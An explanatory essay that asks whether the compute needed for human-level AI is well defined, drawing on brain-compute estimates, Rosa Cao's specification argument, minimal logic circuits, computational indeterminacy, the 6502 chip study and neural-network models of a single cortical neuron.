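# Is the compute needed for human-level AI performance well defined?

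## What the question asks

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) have often started from the human brain. The brain already does what a human-level AI system would have to do, so knowing how much computation the brain performs would give some evidence about how large a computer such a system needs. Computation in this sense is usually called compute, which means the number of basic arithmetic steps that a machine carries out, or can carry out each second.

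*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) reviews published estimates that range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. The spread has more than one cause. Many authors count the signals that pass between brain cells and assume about one operation for each. Their results range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mainly because they assume different numbers of connections and different rates of signalling. Better measurements would narrow that gap. The 10⁴³ figure comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), who estimated the compute needed for a simulation that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. They gave 10¹⁵ for a much coarser model. Measurement can't reconcile these two figures, because they are for simulations at different levels of detail.

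Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford University, thinks this problem is fundamental to the exercise. In her view, we have to say what a model of the brain must get right before asking how much compute it needs.

### Why forecasters wanted the number

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to the subject in the early 1970s, frustrated that his mainframe was far too slow to do simple stereoscopic vision in real time, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. An estimate of the brain's computing power gives forecasters something close to a date for human-level AI if hardware is the bottleneck, but it is of little use if McCarthy was right.

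Moravec took the second view. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he wrote that computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second (100 million MIPS). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

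Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the same type of forecast with a number a hundred times larger. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), equates the human brain with 10¹⁶ calculations per second and gives about 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy that much. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", in a passage that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes, and considered understanding the brain's software even more important.

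Carlsmith did his work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might do what people do, because the answer affects which grants are worth making. (Coefficient Giving (2025) is the same organisation, which announced its new name that November.) He consulted more than thirty experts, and Open Philanthropy published notes of many of the conversations. His colleague Ajeya Cotra then used the estimates to forecast when it would become feasible to train various AI systems. A *biological anchor* is a quantity from biology used in this way to estimate the compute that advanced AI will need.

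### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching *dendrites* that receive signals, and a long *axon* that carries signals away. Pumps and channels in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, more channels open and a brief electrical pulse, a *spike*, travels down the axon. The axon ends at *synapses*, the junctions with other neurons. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and bind to the receiving neuron. This raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, making it more or less likely to fire.

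Modellers often use one number, the synaptic weight, to summarise how strongly one neuron's signal affects another. These weights change with experience, which is part of how the brain learns. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith prefers estimates that the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second.

Some signalling chemicals also diffuse through whole neighbourhoods of cells, some neurons pass current directly to each other, and non-neuronal cells called glia may take part in processing. Every modeller has to leave out some detail. The *level of detail* of a brain model is the smallest kind of biological part it represents, such as neurons, the ion channels in their membranes, or individual molecules.

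### Operations, speeds and deadlines

Carlsmith measures compute in floating-point operations. One *FLOP* is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores in something like scientific notation. *FLOP/s* is the number of such operations per second. It is easily confused with FLOP, but it measures speed rather than the amount of work.

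The difference between the compute needed to run a system and the compute needed to produce it is clearest in machine learning. *Running compute* is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system, and *training compute* is the total FLOP spent to produce a system by machine learning. ResNet-152, a network that recognises images, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, so running it at ten pictures a second takes about 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more than classifying one picture, because training consists of running a system over and over and adjusting it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played nearly five million games against itself during training. Moravec's, Kurzweil's and Carlsmith's numbers for the brain are estimates of running compute, and deriving training compute from them takes further assumptions.

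The speed required for a task is also undefined without a deadline. A machine needs about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to finish a 10¹⁸ FLOP job in an hour, but under 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s to finish it in a week. Carlsmith's examples of human tasks therefore have time limits: an hour to write code for a complex software problem, six hours for a set of questions from the Putnam mathematics competition, and a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*.

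The compute needed also depends on the type of machine. A computer with enough memory could store the right answer to every possible input and look it up with hardly any arithmetic. Carlsmith excludes such cases by assuming that memory and communication are adequate but not absurdly abundant. One therefore can't tell from his numbers which actual computer would suffice. Eric Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, complained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019* (2019) that people do not agree on how to define a FLOP. He still thought the unit was fine for this purpose because other uncertainties are much larger.

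### Cao's claim

Open Philanthropy's two-page summary, *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), paraphrases the main points Cao made to Carlsmith. She does not believe that any one description of the brain's computation is the true one that all others approximate. Many computational models of a brain are possible, and each will reproduce certain types of behaviour in certain circumstances, to within a certain error tolerance. Nobody can tell which biological processes belong in the model, or how precisely to represent them, until they have settled which input-output relation matters and "how the relevant outputs need to be produced".

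Carlsmith's software task shows how much there is to settle. Before the task has a compute cost, someone has to fix five things, which together make up a *specification*:

- The *input-output relation* is the rule saying which outputs a system must produce for which inputs. Here a written description goes in, and code that solves the described problem has to come out.
- The *input range* is the set of inputs on which the model has to be right. Beginners' exercises would be one range, and everything a professional programmer might meet in a career would be a far wider one.
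- The *error tolerance* is how far, or how often, the model's output may differ from the target and still count as a match. A system that may fail on one problem in ten is a different purchase from one that may fail on one in ten thousand.
- The time limit is an hour.
- The type of machine might be a digital computer that works in FLOP and has an ordinary amount of memory.

Cao's phrase about how the outputs are produced covers the time limit and the machine, and it can also cover the model's internal workings. Someone who wants those to resemble a brain's also has to specify the level of detail at which they should do so.

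Carlsmith concedes that defining tasks precisely can be arduous, but he assumes that it can be done because little in his argument depends on the details. This is fairly reasonable for his purpose. He is looking for enough compute to perform any cognitive task the brain can do, and a large enough amount would suffice however those tasks were defined. The assumption is much harder to defend if someone reads his result as *the* compute of the brain.

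Differences between brains and computers give Cao a further reason for doubt. In a digital chip, all that matters about a transistor is whether its voltage is above or below a threshold, and engineers work hard to protect that variable from everything else happening in the material. The brain has no such protection, and its functions depend on its biochemistry and exploit it. The brain's proteins interact on their own, but a computer may need a lot of compute to simulate them. The compute needed to simulate a process is therefore a poor measure of how much that process contributes to a task.

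None of this commits Cao to a large compute estimate. She thinks a model with only the dynamics that matter for some set of cognitive tasks might not take much compute to run. She adds that this thought experiment is hard to judge, since nobody has a principled procedure for picking out those dynamics. She also mentions that computational modellers had failed to capture the behaviour of the bacterium *E. coli*, a single cell, despite much effort and computing power. Their failure is good evidence that the right simplifications are hard to find, but much weaker evidence that a simplified model would take a lot of compute to run.

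Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations at the University of Waterloo, agrees with Cao that no brain model or level of detail is privileged, but he is less troubled by the consequences. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), he says that one can specify a set of functions and a required degree of similarity to human behaviour and to biological data, and then build a model that meets them. His SPAUN simulation, with six and a half million model neurons, performs several perception, pattern-recognition and movement tasks. A model of how the brain grows and maintains itself would need different details from a model of a cognitive task "to within a given standard of error". Cao's premise therefore allows a valid compute figure for each specification, but not one that is independent of any specification.

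### Bricks and steel

Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's compute to studying a bridge. Suppose you want to build a bridge over the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists, so you study it. If it is brick, you count the bricks. If it is steel, you try to work out how many bricks could replace a given amount of steel. If you conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, you have learned a *sufficient* number but not the minimum, because a cleverer design might need far fewer.

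*Sufficient compute* is an amount that is enough to meet a specification, though less might do. *Minimum compute* is the smallest amount that can meet it on a given type of machine. The brain does not run on FLOP, so what it does has to be converted into FLOP, and there are two main ways of doing this. The *mechanistic method* estimates the compute needed to run a model of the brain's signalling mechanisms. The *functional method* takes an artificial system that does the job of one brain region, works out how much compute that system uses, and scales up to the whole brain. If either method succeeds, it gives an estimate of sufficient compute.

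Carlsmith considers it ill-posed to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to. Brick bridges are possible, but the question doesn't specify what the two bridges should have in common, such as the load they carry, their weight, or the layout of their parts. Kurzweil's equals sign leaves the same thing unspecified. Carlsmith distinguishes four families of meaning for "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain", finds problems with all of them, and declines to estimate any such equivalent in the main body of his report.

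In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought part of the difficulty might not matter in practice, because requiring a system to work in a brain-like way, as well as match the brain's performance, should hardly change the compute estimate. He argued that the brain can do an enormous variety of tasks on many different inputs. For at least one task, on some inputs, its method probably comes within a factor of ten or a hundred of the best possible algorithm while using a large share of the brain's resources. A system that matches the brain on everything must also match it there, and it cannot do so with much less compute.

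Christiano supports the middle step with examples from computing. Many algorithms on 1960s computers, such as those for sorting, were already close to optimal. Another example is deciding whether a logical formula with *n* variables can be true. The crude method tries all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false values. Other methods are vastly faster on many formulas, but most computer scientists suspect that no method is much faster on every formula.

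The argument is clever, but Carlsmith did not investigate whether its key premise holds for brains. Even if it does, the argument meets only part of Cao's demand. It makes the inner workings matter less by making the range of inputs as wide as possible. If we restrict that range to the work of a translator or a radiologist, there may be no task left on which the brain is both near the optimum and working at full capacity.

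### Undefined or unknown

People who distrust brain estimates often confuse the complaint that a quantity is undefined with the complaint that it is unknown. A quantity is *undefined* when its specification is incomplete, so that several numbers are equally correct and someone has to decide between them, because more data will not settle it. It is *defined but unknown* when the specification is complete and a number exists, but nobody has yet found it, which would take an experiment or a proof. For example, the brick equivalent of a steel bridge is undefined, but the smallest number of standard bricks that will carry a ten-tonne lorry over a particular river is defined, though quite possibly nobody knows it.

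Jonas, who expected error bars of something like ten orders of magnitude on any brain estimate, had complaints of both types. He was fairly confident that the visual system does not sort objects into a fixed list of categories, which leaves open what its task is. He was also unsure whether to draw the boundary of a computing unit around a neuron, a single receptor on it, or a whole brain region. Both are gaps in the specification, although knowing more biology would help fill them sensibly. He also worried that many specialists in the electrical activity of cells would say they do not know what individual neurons are doing, which is a gap in knowledge rather than in the specification.

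In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019), De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, gives a clearer example of an unanswered question. The question is how a neuron responds to a particular pattern of signals arriving at its synapses, spread over space and time. It is well defined, but in 2019 no technique could reliably answer it. De Schutter also warned against confusing the question of how to build AI with the question of which features of the brain produce intelligence. An AI system might have very little in common with a brain, so a forecaster may need an answer to the first question while neuroscientists still can't answer the second.

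An undefined number can still be useful. If every specification that a forecaster would accept gave a figure between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would hardly matter that nobody had chosen among them. If the figures were ten orders of magnitude apart, the choice would decide the forecast. Cao's point about what must come first holds either way, but how much it undermines a forecast depends on how much the number varies between acceptable specifications.

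## A logic gate and a microprocessor

For a very small device, we can calculate exactly how much a compute figure changes when the specification changes. A *logic gate* takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs a 0 or a 1. An XOR gate ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A NAND gate ("not and") outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Any logic gate can be built from NAND gates alone, and XOR takes four of them.

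Gate 1 receives the two inputs, A and B. Gate 2 receives A and the output of gate 1, and gate 3 receives B and the output of gate 1. Gate 4 receives the outputs of gates 2 and 3, and its output is A XOR B.

| A | B | Gate 1 (plain NAND) | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

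No arrangement of three NAND gates works, and there are few enough arrangements to check. So the minimum is four gates if the output must be right on all four rows and the machine has only NAND gates.

Fewer gates are needed if some errors are allowed. Gate 1, a single NAND gate, agrees with XOR on three of the four rows, so one gate is enough if one wrong row is acceptable. If two wrong rows are acceptable, no gates are needed, because a wire that always carries 0 matches XOR on two rows. The tolerance must also specify how often each input occurs. If 0,0 occurs nine times in ten, the single NAND gate is wrong nine times in ten.

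If the input range excludes 0,0, one NAND gate meets the specification exactly.

The number of operations also depends on which ones the machine has built in. XOR takes one gate if the machine has an XOR gate. With only AND, OR and NOT gates, the usual circuit computes "A or B, and not both", which takes four gates, or three if NOT gates aren't counted. Counting in FLOP involves the same sort of choice. As Carlsmith notes, a FLOP is itself made up of many simpler logic operations, so counting in FLOP amounts to assuming a machine with arithmetic built in.

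Finally, signals in the NAND circuit pass through three gates in a row, and no NAND circuit can compute XOR with only two in a row. If the deadline were shorter than three gate delays, no NAND circuit could compute XOR in time.

### The smallest circuit

Once all of this is fixed, a minimum exists. Gate counts are whole numbers and at least one circuit works, so there must be a smallest working circuit, or several that tie. A computer can find it for small functions. *Optimum Network Design Using NOR and NOR-AND Gates by Integer Programming* (Baugh, Ibaraki and colleagues, 1969) gives the best networks of NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0, for every function of three inputs.

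For a few functions, the minimum number of gates has been proved for any number of inputs. One is XOR on *n* inputs, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs exactly 3(*n* − 1) gates to compute it, not counting the NOT gates. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2025) builds on this result, which is due to Claus Schnorr. Schnorr showed that in a smallest circuit every input must feed two gates, and that one of those must feed a further gate. Fixing that input at 0 or 1 makes at least three gates unnecessary and leaves XOR on one input fewer, or its opposite. This can be repeated *n* − 1 times, so the original circuit had at least 3(*n* − 1) gates. A chain of two-input XOR circuits uses exactly that many.

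XOR on 100 inputs therefore needs 297 gates. If 99 of the inputs are always 0, it needs none, because the output equals the remaining input. Restricting the input range saved three gates in the two-input case, but it can save every gate in a circuit.

Few functions are this well understood. Carmosino and colleagues list a function that depends on the remainder when the number of 1s in its input is divided by four. It needs at least about 4*n* gates, and the best known circuit uses about 5*n*. The minimum is defined, but we know only that it lies between these two figures.

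The gap between how many gates a function needs and how many anyone can prove it needs is usually far wider. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that almost all functions of *n* inputs need on the order of 2ⁿ/*n* gates, because there are vastly more functions than small circuits. But the best proven lower bound for a specific function in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, is only about 5*n* gates. For 30 inputs, 2ⁿ/*n* is roughly 36 million and 5*n* is 150.

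The general task of finding the fewest gates that compute a function, given its full table, is called the *Minimum Circuit Size Problem*. Trying every circuit soon becomes infeasible, and most researchers believe that no efficient method exists, but they have not proved it. Whether the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, has been open for nearly fifty years, and *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem is ETH-hard* (2024) cites known barriers to a proof.

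However, Shuichi Hirahara has proved that the problem is NP-hard under randomised reductions when the table leaves some outputs unspecified. XOR with 0,0 ruled out is a small example of such a table. This version is closer to a forecaster's problem, since nobody needs an AI system to be right on every conceivable input.

All this makes it hard to determine the minimum compute for a large task. It affects estimates of sufficient compute much less, because any circuit that performs the task provides such an estimate.

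### Which voltage is 1?

The 0s and 1s have been taken as given so far, but a physical gate only has voltages. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate that works with two ranges, 0.2–0.7 volts and 1.0–1.5 volts. Its output is in the high range when both inputs are, and in the low range otherwise. Nothing inside the gate determines which range means 1. If high means 1, it is an AND gate, but if low means 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate.

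Philosophers call this *computational indeterminacy*, and Oron Shagrir's work on it is the most influential. It is very common. Some functions, such as NOT, stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped, but only one in 65,536 five-input functions does.

This kind of indeterminacy hardly affects compute estimates, though. Swapping the labels throughout the XOR circuit turns every NAND gate into a NOR gate, and the circuit then computes the opposite of XOR, still with four gates. Adding a fifth NAND gate to the original circuit to reverse its output would compute the same function. In general, the swap can be made by putting a NOT gate on each input and on the output, which adds at most *n* + 1 gates to a function with *n* inputs and one output. For a function of 30 inputs that is at most 31 extra gates, while most such functions need millions.

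How finely someone groups the physical states can matter much more. Fresco and colleagues adapt an example of Shagrir's, in which a device has three voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. The device is an OR gate if the middle range counts as high and an AND gate if it counts as low. To keep all three ranges apart, a binary machine can use two wires for each signal, one for "at least middle" and one for "high". This takes two gates instead of one, an OR gate for the "at least middle" wires and an AND gate for the "high" wires.

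It can rise much further, as with a box whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages. If we distinguish only between zero and more than zero, the box is an OR gate. If we distinguish 1,024 levels on each input, it's an adder for ten-digit binary numbers. The textbook design for that adder uses 47 AND, OR and XOR gates.

Fresco and colleagues point out that a box like this also multiplies if one reads the voltages as logarithms. They argue that part of a locust neuron that detects approaching objects can be read both ways. Multiplying two ten-digit binary numbers takes about 500 gates by the schoolbook method, but a machine that can store the numbers as logarithms needs only the adder. So a relabelling more elaborate than swapping 0 and 1 can change the number of gates needed, if the machine has to work in a different code.

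The grouping problem is the one that matters for brains, where it takes the form of choosing a level of detail.

### What settles the computation

One answer, based on mechanism, comes from Gualtiero Piccinini, who identifies a computing system by what its parts do to the states they process, regardless of what those states represent. Someone applying this approach to the three-range device would look at the component that receives its output. If that component switches at 5.5 volts and the middle range ends at 5, the middle range counts as low. This gives a reason to choose one grouping over another, which is most of what a compute estimate requires.

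Joe Dewhurst ties the computation even more tightly to physical properties such as the particular voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, and so would two electrical AND gates that run at different voltages. If so, it would make no sense to ask whether a chip can do a brain's job, because that question assumes that different materials can compute the same thing.

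Shagrir and Mark Sprevak appeal instead to *content*, meaning what the states represent. Suppose two smoke detectors feed the two-range gate, and its output controls an alarm. If high voltage means smoke, the alarm sounds only when both detectors sense smoke, and the gate computes AND. If low voltage means smoke, the alarm sounds when either detector senses it, and the gate computes OR. But this approach needs a theory of what makes a physical state represent anything, and philosophers do not agree on one.

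Fresco and colleagues don't think indeterminacy has to be eliminated. They think a scientist who claims that a neuron computes one function rather than another needs a further reason, which may have to come from the structures around the neuron.

Hilary Putnam went much further in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that even a rock can be described as running a program. Over seven minutes, the rock's exact physical state is different in each minute. For a program that alternates between two states, X and Y, we can define X as whatever state the rock was in during the odd minutes and Y as whatever state it was in during the even ones. The rock has then gone through the program's states in the right order, and the same method works for any program of this kind. John Searle similarly suggested that the molecules in the wall behind him must contain some pattern that matches a word processor.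 If computing requires only such a match, everything computes everything, and no computation requires any particular amount of hardware.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a program only if it would also have followed the program in situations that did not arise. Nothing suggests the rock would have done so if it had been in another state or if something had pushed it. Chalmers found that a rock with a clock and a dial could still meet this requirement for very simple programs, so he also required that, when a program's state has several parts, separate parts of the physical system correspond to them.

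I find the reply convincing for compute estimates in particular, because a specification already contains most of it.

The XOR circuit has to give the right output for whichever of the four inputs it receives. Putnam's rock matches only a single run that has already happened, and whoever labels its states has to know the program's sequence of states beforehand, so the labeller does all the computing.

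### Neuroscience on a 6502

Indeterminacy aside, would enough data about a device reveal what it computes? Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. (Carlsmith interviewed the same Eric Jonas.) The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the packaging, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, which made it possible to simulate every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

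Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated the first ten seconds of each. They already had a good explanation of how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder or a small store called a register. They wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to that explanation.

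They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only one game belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happened to need at start-up and another didn't, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

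The other methods did little better:

- An analysis of the wiring diagram sorted transistors into several types, though the chip has only one physical type.
- Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples they displayed was directly involved in setting it.
- Average activity in different regions showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information flowed.
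- A statistical test of which regions influence which found some real connections, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator (which holds results), but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.
- Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. This was correct, but a long way from an account of how the chip processes instructions.

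Jonas and Kording had all the measurements they could want, so a lack of data can't explain the result. They partly blame their experiments, because starting a game uses many functions at once. The damage would have been easier to interpret if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation. They also lacked a theory of what to look for. Someone who knows that processors contain adders, for example, can search for one. Their methods also weren't designed to find parts nested within larger parts. They accept that brains differ from processors in many ways, but see little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains. Their conclusion seems fair, although a test on one chip running three start-up sequences can't show how well the methods would work with better-chosen tasks.

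The methods missed the chip's instructions, which are defined in its manual but were unknown to anyone relying on the methods alone. The simulation worked without any understanding of the instructions, because copying every transistor was enough to reproduce the chip's behaviour. But it took so much compute that it ran at only about 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the Atari's chip ran at more than a million. Hobbyists' emulators, which follow the instructions and ignore the transistors, play the same games at full speed on ordinary computers. Someone who didn't know about the instructions could only have estimated the compute needed for the transistor-level copy. That much compute would be sufficient, but it would be far more than the minimum.

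The damage experiment also shows how much the set of necessary transistors depends on the range of inputs. Nearly half the transistors could fail, one at a time, without stopping any of the three games from drawing a frame. Many of these would surely matter to other programs. Even for the three games, it might not be possible to remove them all together, since some may serve as backups for others.

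Even an exhaustive search may not single out one computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to check every part. They found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly, and on average about 536 consistent ways to read the units in each one as logic gates. They found this many even though the input-output relation and the standards for a good explanation were both fixed. Anyone who wants a copy to use the network's algorithm, and not only match its outputs, therefore has to specify which reading counts, because no further measurement of the network will settle the choice.

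A neuron is a much harder case than the network or the chip. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of their conversation, Jonas told Carlsmith that even with a billion transistors he would not know how to build a reasonable simulation of a neuron.

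## A single cortical neuron

Neuroscientists have built models of neurons at many levels of detail. Carlsmith estimates the compute needed for five of them, and the most detailed needs roughly a hundred billion times as much as the simplest.

The simplest of the five models is a ReLU, a common unit in artificial neural networks. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to produce spikes, and it can match patterns such as firing that slows down under a steady input. The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the ion currents behind each spike. Its single-compartment version ignores the cell's shape and gives the whole cell one voltage. Etay Hay and colleagues' 2011 model follows the branching shape of a real cell, using 639 compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. For the fifth model, Beniaguev,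 Segev and London trained a neural network to imitate Hay's model (*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, 2020).

| Model | What it reproduces | Cost per time step | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | An output comparable to a firing rate | 1 FLOP per 10 ms | 10² | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | Spikes and common firing patterns | 13 FLOP per 1 ms | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
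| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | The currents that make a cell spike | 120 FLOP per 0.1 ms | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Beniaguev network | The spikes and cell-body voltage of Hay's model | 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per 1 ms | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Hay | Voltages and currents throughout a branching cell | perhaps 10¹⁰ FLOP per 1 ms | perhaps 10¹³ | perhaps 10²⁴ |

The rows don't all have the same input-output relation. The compute figures for the first three models are for an input that has already been summed, while the last two models start from spikes arriving at individual synapses. Carlsmith counts the synapses' compute separately. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second at each, and 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, the synapses take between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron. That could far exceed the compute for the ReLU, but it would at most double the compute for Hodgkin–Huxley.

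The totals also assume that a model recalculates at every time step. Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate, which Carlsmith reviews, appears to count compute only when a neuron spikes. Each spike adds 1,200 FLOP, enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for one millisecond. For a neuron that spikes once a second, the result is a thousandth of the figure in the table.

The figure for Hay's model is very rough. Carlsmith multiplied the network's compute by about a thousand because a 2019 version of the preprint reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation. A ratio of running times can differ greatly from a ratio of FLOP, especially if the two programs suit different hardware.

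### A network that imitates a neuron

The jump from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ in the table is based on one 2021 paper in *Neuron*. Beniaguev and colleagues asked how large a neural network has to be to reproduce a cortical neuron's input-output relation. They used Hay's simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex, and did not test the network against a living cell.

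They put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each of the 639 compartments, for a total of 1,278 inputs. They then fed the simulation random spikes at rates that varied over time and recorded its response. At the high end, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. The simulated cell spiked about once a second on average. For every millisecond, the network had to predict from the recent input whether the cell would spike and what the voltage at its cell body would be.

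The network's voltage predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.71 millivolts and accounted for 94.6% of the variance. Its spike predictions had an AUC of 0.9911. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

That result is less demanding than it sounds, because about 999 in every 1,000 milliseconds have no spike. Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold for turning scores into spikes that gave false alarms in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, which is about two false alarms a second, compared with one real spike. Many of these false alarms may be near misses, though. The team points out that a network that predicted every spike exactly one millisecond late would get none of them right on a strict count, even though its output would be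 very good.

A temporally convolutional network with seven layers and 128 channels (in effect, units) per layer fit well. Such a network applies the same weights to a sliding window of recent input. Fully connected networks, in which each unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, did not fit well.

Carlsmith worked out the network's compute from its code, and the lead author told him that the result looked about right. In each millisecond, each of the 128 units in the first layer multiplies 35 milliseconds of all 1,278 inputs by its weights and adds up the products. That takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-adds. The other six layers do the same with the 128 outputs of the previous layer, which takes 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. The total is about 9.2 million multiply-adds per millisecond. Each multiply-add is two FLOP, so the network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

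The figure for the later layers may be too high, since Beniaguev and colleagues gave them shorter windows than the first layer. But the first layer alone takes over 10¹⁰ FLOP/s on an ordinary machine. Nearly all of those operations multiply by zero, because even at the high end only about 16 spikes arrive in a millisecond. A machine that could skip the zeros would need about 72,000 additions for the first layer each millisecond, instead of 5.7 million multiply-adds.

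Beniaguev and colleagues traced the need for so many layers to the NMDA receptor, a type of channel at excitatory synapses. It lets through more current when the voltage around it is already raised, and its effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. The effect of one input therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring inputs. When they removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, scoring 0.9913 with a voltage error of 0.58 millivolts.

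The number of layers is a poor guide to compute, so it doesn't show that NMDA receptors greatly increase the compute needed to reproduce a neuron. The team also tried a one-layer network on the full simulation, with a window of 43 milliseconds, and it scored 0.9769. By the same arithmetic, that network needs about 7 million multiply-adds per millisecond, so going from one layer to seven increased the compute by only about 30%.

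### A cheaper imitation of the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, because training might have missed a much smaller network that performs equally well. The figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is therefore an estimate of sufficient compute.

Their first, simpler experiment suggests that this figure could be far above the minimum. They trained a network to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that keeps a running total of its inputs, lets the total leak away, and spikes when it reaches a threshold. One hidden unit was enough for an AUC of 0.9971. But that unit multiplies 100 inputs over 80 milliseconds by its weights, which takes 16,000 FLOP for each millisecond of simulated time. By Izhikevich's count, an integrate-and-fire neuron needs 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, plus an addition for each spike that arrives. The network needs about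 a thousand times more compute because it doesn't store a running total, so it has to add up the last 80 milliseconds of inputs again every millisecond.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, built a model with a set of memory units, each holding a number that decays at its own learned rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer combines the synaptic input with the current memories and computes how to update them. A weighted sum of the memories then gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

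They trained this model on the data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released, and kept that team's threshold for a good fit, an AUC of 0.991. They found that the model needs between 10 and 20 memory units to reach this threshold. They also tried a version, Branch-ELM, that first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite.

| Model | Trained parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev network | about 10,000,000 | 0.991 |
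| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 |
| Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron with one memory unit and no hidden layer | 1,286 | 0.9255 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.9117 |

Branch-ELM uses each of its weights about once a millisecond, so the smallest version that passed the threshold needs very roughly 10⁷ FLOP/s, about a thousand times less than the convolutional network. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total would fall from 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to something like 10¹⁸.

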